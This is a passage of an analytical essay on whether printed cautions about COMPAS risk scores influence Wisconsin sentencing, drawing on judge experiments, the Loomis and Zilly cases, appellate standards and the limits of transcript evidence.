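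How well a warning could work depends on why people follow a score. If they follow it because they believe it, a warning that weakens their belief should reduce its influence. If the number affects them as the dice did, a warning will probably do little, since people who roll dice already know that the result is irrelevant. Nobody in the altered-score experiment saw a warning, so that experiment can't settle the question. Fogliato and colleagues found that people stayed closer to a tool's estimate if they had answered before seeing it, which is some evidence against simple anchoring.

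Both explanations could be true of the same judge. The warning might persuade the judge to give a risk score of 8 less weight, while the score still influences the length of the sentence. That would be more consistent with the warning having a small effect than with it having none.

### Judges told to ignore what they know

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested a related skill in experiments with real judges in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information* (2005). They gave some judges written cases that included information the law did not allow them to use, and compared these judges' decisions with those of judges who had not seen the information.

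The judges had difficulty ignoring several kinds of information:

- a demand that one side had made during settlement talks
- a private conversation between a lawyer and a client
- the sexual history of a woman who said she had been raped
- a plaintiff's criminal convictions
- facts that the government had promised not to use at sentencing

This information influenced judges even when the researchers had reminded them that it was inadmissible, or when the judges had ruled it inadmissible themselves.

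Judges did better in some criminal cases. They seemed able to ignore what a search had turned up when deciding whether the police had good enough grounds for it, and to ignore a statement that the police had obtained unlawfully. *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), a blog post about the research, reports that 17.7 percent of judges convicted the defendant if they had not heard the statement, and 20.7 percent convicted if they had. The difference is not statistically significant, but an experiment would need several thousand judges to detect a three-point gap reliably, so the statement may still have had some influence.

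The settlement demand is probably the closest match to a risk score, since both give the judge a number. The facts excluded from sentencing are the closest match to the decision Wisconsin judges face. Judges struggled with both, which is a bad sign for the warning. The unlawful statement is less similar, because judges are used to excluding such evidence and the rule clearly bars them from using it at all.

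Wisconsin's rule is harder to apply because it allows some uses of a score and forbids others. It is easier in one respect, since a judge doesn't have to ignore the score entirely. But a judge who gives the score slightly too much weight has no obvious way to notice.

Research on jurors also suggests that judges and lay people may respond differently to warnings. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* describes a pooled analysis of experiments in which a judge told jurors to disregard evidence. The evidence still had a small but consistent influence on verdicts. When it favoured the prosecution, the instruction worked less well if the judge gave no reason or explained that the evidence had been obtained illegally. By contrast, the judges studied by Wistrich and colleagues were comparatively good at disregarding an illegally obtained statement.

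Judges may accept a legal reason that jurors regard as a technicality, so they might also take a caution from their own Supreme Court more seriously than Engel and Grgić-Hlača's participants did. The analysis of jurors supports giving reasons for a warning, as Wisconsin's does. Temple Law School also notes that jurors may resist being told what not to think, and some judges dislike it too.

A direct test would give judges the same case and risk score, and show a warning to a randomly chosen half. It would need many judges. Skeem and colleagues recruited 340 for their study of rich and poor defendants. If 170 saw a warning and 170 did not, and about half of each group chose incarceration, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point effect reliably would take more than 1,500 judges in each group. Asking for sentence lengths,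 or giving each judge several cases, would reduce that number. But each judge would have to stay in one group, because a judge who has read the warning in one case can't decide the next as if they hadn't.

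## Court records before and after the Wisconsin ruling

Eric Loomis's presentence report already contained a written caution, so his sentencing was an informal test of one. Court records like his show how a judge used a score that came with a caution and how higher courts reacted, though they can't replace a randomised experiment with judges.

### The caution in Loomis's report

In *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), quotes the text that accompanied the COMPAS scores in July 2013. The text explained that COMPAS predicts the general likelihood of another crime, based on people with a similar history. It recommended using the scores to choose people for treatment programmes and to set the conditions of supervision, and ended with a reminder that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone is incarcerated.

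At the hearing that August, the prosecutor nevertheless told Judge Scott Horne that Loomis's three high scores were factors in choosing the sentence. Horne said that COMPAS had identified Loomis as a high risk to the community. He then ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision, and the risk tools. That meant incarceration, so Horne had given the score as one reason for the kind of decision that the caution excluded.

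Horne may have thought a score could be one reason among several without "determining" anything. His training may also have mattered. At a hearing in July 2014, he said judges were consistently trained to use COMPAS to decide between prison and community supervision. But slides in the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS* list "In/Out Decision Tool" among the things COMPAS is not. The slides are undated, and Horne's remark doesn't identify who trained the judges. If he described the training correctly, judges were repeatedly taught the opposite of the one- or two-line printed warning.

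### "Exactly the same" sentence

Loomis's request for a new sentencing hearing went to Horne, who had to assess his own reasoning. In January 2015, nearly 17 months after the sentencing, Horne said that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" if the report had never mentioned COMPAS. He said he had used it to corroborate what the other factors already suggested.

The score could offer only limited corroboration because it came largely from facts Horne already had. The assessment listed 21 questions and answers, mostly about Loomis's record, including 12 earlier arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Horne had separately cited Loomis's record on supervision as a reason to refuse probation. A judge who treats the score as confirmation of that record is partly counting the same facts twice.

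The State had argued before Horne that he did not rely on COMPAS, but dropped that argument on appeal. When the Court of Appeals sent the case to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, it described the score as a factor in the sentence. Rosenberg also pointed to *State v. Travis* (2013), in which the Supreme Court had held that a judge's later denial doesn't settle whether the judge relied on a piece of information.

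The Wisconsin Supreme Court still concluded that Horne had given the score "little or no weight". It reasoned that he knew the main limits on using COMPAS because the presentence report stated them. He had not seen the five cautions the court was introducing. But they were meant partly to stop judges from giving scores too much weight, and Horne had said that the score made no difference.

In the first part of this reasoning, a printed caution counts as evidence that the judge followed it. But the hearing transcript shows that Horne mentioned the score when he refused probation, which suggests he did not follow the caution. The second part depends on Horne's account of how he would have sentenced Loomis without a score, a decision he never had to make.

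Horne's account may still be right, because he had strong reasons for the sentence apart from COMPAS. Prosecutors had dropped three charges connected with the drive-by shooting on the understanding that the judge could still consider them. Horne didn't believe Loomis's claim that he had only driven the car afterwards, and he treated the shooting as a serious aggravating factor. Loomis's lawyer told the justices that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never referred to COMPAS.

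Horne did change a sentence when the mistake was clear. At the same 2013 hearing, he had sentenced Loomis in a separate case for selling prescription pills, wrongly believing that the sale had led to someone's death. The State conceded the error, and Horne modified that sentence. He could simply remove the death from his reasoning, but a warning that a score deserves less weight doesn't give a judge a specific error to correct.

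### Paul Zilly and the developer's testimony

Six months before Loomis's sentencing, another Wisconsin judge gave a risk score a much more prominent role. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* describes the case of Paul Zilly, a 48-year-old construction worker who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. His lawyer and the prosecutor agreed on a plea deal of one year in county jail, followed by supervision.

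COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violent crime and a medium risk for reoffending in general. Judge James Babler told the court that the assessment was "about as bad as it could be", although the general score could have been higher. He rejected the plea deal and sentenced Zilly to two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

A public defender challenged the sentence and called Tim Brennan, the creator of COMPAS, as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. He had gradually become more open to its use in court but disliked the idea of a judge using it as the only evidence. In November 2013, nine months after the original hearing, Babler reduced the sentence to 18 months, which he said he probably would have given without COMPAS.

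By Babler's own estimate, the score added six months to the sentence, half of the extra year he imposed beyond the agreed 12 months, and he would have exceeded the deal even without it. That is a more modest effect than the one in ProPublica's comparison, in which a judge gives someone the maximum sentence because of a top score.

Neither judge could observe what he would have done without the score. Babler's statement is somewhat more persuasive than Horne's because he was admitting something that reflected poorly on him. But it also gave him a tactful way to shorten a sentence that he may have come to see as too harsh for other reasons.

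### Testimony compared with a printed warning

Brennan, who built COMPAS, told the judge in Zilly's case that the tool was not developed for use at sentencing. This was Brennan's main point, and after hearing it the judge took six months off Zilly's sentence. Judges now read much the same point in presentence reports, as one of the cautions that Wisconsin requires.

Testimony has some advantages over a printed warning. The judge can question the witness, and the witness can respond to how the judge used the defendant's score. A witness who invented the tool is also hard to ignore. A printed warning is the same for every defendant, and nobody has to explain how it applies to the case.

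But testimony doesn't always change a sentence either. The psychologist who testified for Loomis also said that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about incarceration, and Horne left the sentence unchanged. The witness's authority might explain the different results. The importance of the score might also explain them, since Babler had relied heavily on it when he rejected a deal that both sides wanted, while Horne had a shooting to consider. A warning of any kind can't change a sentence much if the score had little influence on it.

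A printed warning reaches the judge before the decision and costs almost nothing to repeat. Zilly needed a lawyer, an expert and another hearing, all after the judge had sent him to prison. Wisconsin's required warning contains only the general caution about group data, but a written warning could be more specific. The *Loomis* opinion quotes the corrections department's explanation that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will get a medium or high violence score even without any violent offence. A judge could check those facts against the defendant's record.

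### What a defendant has to prove on appeal

The ruling requires the warning, but the majority's rules provide no remedy for a report that lacks it. Loomis lost although his judge had never seen the five cautions. He was sentenced before the requirement existed, so a later defendant would have a better argument. The State could still answer, as the justices did in *Loomis*, that the sentence would have been the same with the warning.

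A defendant could also argue that the judge used the score for a forbidden purpose, such as choosing a longer sentence. Wisconsin has since set a demanding test for claims that a judge relied on something improper. The Court of Appeals of Wisconsin's *State v. Alfonzo Morales* (2025) concerned a defendant's silence and not a risk score, but it sets out the test, which comes from a 2022 state Supreme Court decision, *State v. Dodson*. The defendant must:

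- point to the place in the transcript where the judge gave explicit attention to the improper factor and made it part of the basis for the sentence
- show by clear and convincing evidence that it was the "sole cause of a harsher sentence"

The claim also fails if the judge's remark had a reasonable connection to a proper factor.

Alfonzo Morales failed this test. The judge had complained that Morales gave the writer of his presentence report no information and couldn't list anything good he had done in jail. Morales argued that the judge had punished him for staying silent. The appeals court replied that the judge had also cited the gravity of the crime, Morales's character and the need to protect children, and that the complaints were relevant to his character.

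Suppose a judge tells a burglar, "COMPAS rates you as high risk, and this is your fifth burglary, so I am adding a year." Under the same test, the defendant would almost certainly lose. The earlier burglaries could also explain the extra year, and a risk score is clearly connected to protecting the public, which is a proper aim of sentencing.

The *Loomis* ruling requires judges to name factors other than the risk score that support the sentence, which looks like its strictest requirement. But once a judge has named them, it is very hard to prove that the score was the sole cause of the sentence, and this weakens the requirement. It is also easy to meet, because COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, and nearly everyone with a high score has a record that the judge can cite separately. The requirement may still lead a judge to notice that there is no good reason for a harsh sentence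 apart from the score, though an appeal would rarely show whether that had happened.

Defendants can also challenge a sentence because they have a right to one based on accurate information. Under the rules Rosenberg describes, a defendant must prove that the information was wrong and that the judge relied on it. The State must then show that the error was harmless. Because the COMPAS calculation is secret, a defendant would struggle to prove that a score was wrong unless it was based on a mistaken answer about the defendant's record.

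Even a proven mistake in a risk score may not change the sentence. In *State v. Thor L. Jepsen*, the score came from the Static-99R, a tool for sex offenders. The person who wrote the presentence report testified that she would change the score by one point if she asked the questions again, which would have moved Jepsen from "low-moderate" to "low" risk. The trial judge accepted that the report was inaccurate but called the error harmless, saying the sentence would have been the same with the correct score. Horne had said essentially the same thing about his own sentence.

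Defence lawyers may also need to object promptly. On Point, a blog from Wisconsin's State Public Defender, describes the case of Carrie Counihan, whose judge had researched sentences in similar cases without telling her. The Court of Appeals ruled that she had lost the right to complain because her lawyer said nothing at the hearing. The state Supreme Court modified that decision in 2020 but upheld the outcome. A lawyer who has read a presentence report in advance could see that the warning was missing, so staying silent would be risky.

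On Point's sentencing entries from around 2017 to 2019 include several posts about COMPAS but none about an appeal over a missing or ignored warning. These entries are far from a complete record of Wisconsin's appeals, and it is unclear whether any court has overturned a sentence for this reason. Even if none has, that would be weak evidence that judges follow the warning, because such appeals are hard to win.

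Before *Loomis*, the defendant in *State v. Samsa* (2015) appealed for the opposite reason. COMPAS had rated him low risk, and he argued that the trial judge, who disagreed, should have followed the score. He lost, so a judge's freedom to reject a score can hurt defendants as well as help them.

### Keeping the warning up to date

The justices wanted the whole warning updated regularly, not just the caution about Wisconsin's population, but they didn't say who should update it.

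Part of the written warning may have been out of date from the start. It tells judges that COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample. But six months before the ruling, staff received a Wisconsin Department of Corrections notice, *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), effective 25 January. Norming means choosing the comparison group, so a score based on Wisconsin norms would rank someone against other Wisconsin offenders.

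If the department made that change, the statement about a national sample was already out of date for new assessments when the court required it. The caution about validation could still have been correct. Validation means testing whether people with higher scores reoffend more often, and a tool can have local norms without anyone having done this.

It is unclear whether Wisconsin has updated the warning since 2016. An outdated warning could mislead judges in either direction. If a local study found that COMPAS predicted well, judges would be discounting the score for a reason that no longer applied. If the study found that COMPAS predicted poorly for some group, judges would need to know which group and by how much.

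### Similar limits elsewhere

The Wisconsin Supreme Court borrowed much of its approach in *Loomis* from earlier sources. In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court held that judges should not treat risk assessments as aggravating or mitigating circumstances or use them to set the total length of a sentence, but may use them to decide how the offender serves it. The *Loomis* opinion also cites guidance from the National Center for State Courts, which supports using scores to manage an offender's risk but not to decide how severely to punish the offender.

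Indiana's wording seems to give judges more freedom than Wisconsin's. Suspending part of a prison term could count as deciding how someone serves a sentence, so an Indiana judge might be able to use a score to decide between custody and supervision, which Wisconsin judges are not allowed to do.

Wisconsin's corrections department gives its staff more concrete guidance than judges get. It tells them to expect to disagree with a tool such as COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases, because of circumstances the tool doesn't take into account, and encourages them to override it when they do. A staff member who never overrides the score is therefore probably missing something. The warning to judges contains no comparable figure, though 10 percent might not be right for sentencing.

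Mark Boessenecker, a California judge who trains other judges, told ProPublica that a man who had molested a child every day for a year could come out as low risk, probably because he had a job, while a drunk man could look high risk because he was homeless. He said the risk factors are more useful for choosing probation conditions than for deciding who goes to prison. Examples like these can help judges see what kind of fact to look for, but neither he nor ProPublica offers evidence that the training changes sentences.

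### Why transcripts can't show how often scores matter

Loomis's case became famous because his judge mentioned the score aloud, and Zilly's partly because a public defender called the tool's creator to testify. If a high score added two months to a sentence and the judge didn't mention it, the case would probably attract no attention. People who got shorter sentences because of low scores have no reason to appeal, so appeals provide almost no evidence of how scores make sentences more lenient.

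Transcripts can mislead readers about how often risk scores change sentences, as an invented example shows. Two courts each sentence 1,000 people with COMPAS scores. In the first, the score changes 200 sentences, but judges mention it in only 10 of those cases. In the second, it changes 10 sentences and judges mention it every time. The transcripts would show 10 such cases in each court, although the score changed 20 times as many sentences in the first.

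Judges may also mention a score that had no effect on their decision. Some of the bail judges Esthappan interviewed cited scores to justify decisions they already favoured, and by Horne's account, Loomis's sentence was a similar case. Counting the transcripts that mention COMPAS could therefore overestimate or underestimate its influence.

The ruling itself makes transcripts from before and after 2016 harder to compare. Judges now know that they may not use a score to decide whether to send someone to prison, and that an appeal depends on what they say at the hearing. A judge who is still influenced by the score as much as before has good reason to talk about the offender's record instead. Fewer mentions of COMPAS after 2016 would therefore show that judges had changed how they explain sentences, without showing whether the sentences had changed.

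Sentencing data could be more informative, because ProPublica reports that the state stopped putting scores in presentence reports while Loomis's appeal was pending. Judges therefore sentenced first with scores and at most the department's short caution, then without scores, and then with scores and the court's full warning. If the gap in sentence length between high- and low-scoring offenders was wider when judges could see the scores than in the middle period, the increase would estimate how much judges relied on them. A smaller increase after the ruling than before the pause would suggest that the new rules had reduced that reliance.

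Researchers would need COMPAS scores for people sentenced during the pause, when judges didn't see the scores, and would have to account for any changes in the kinds of cases reaching court. They also couldn't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of requiring judges to name independent factors, because the court introduced both on the same day.
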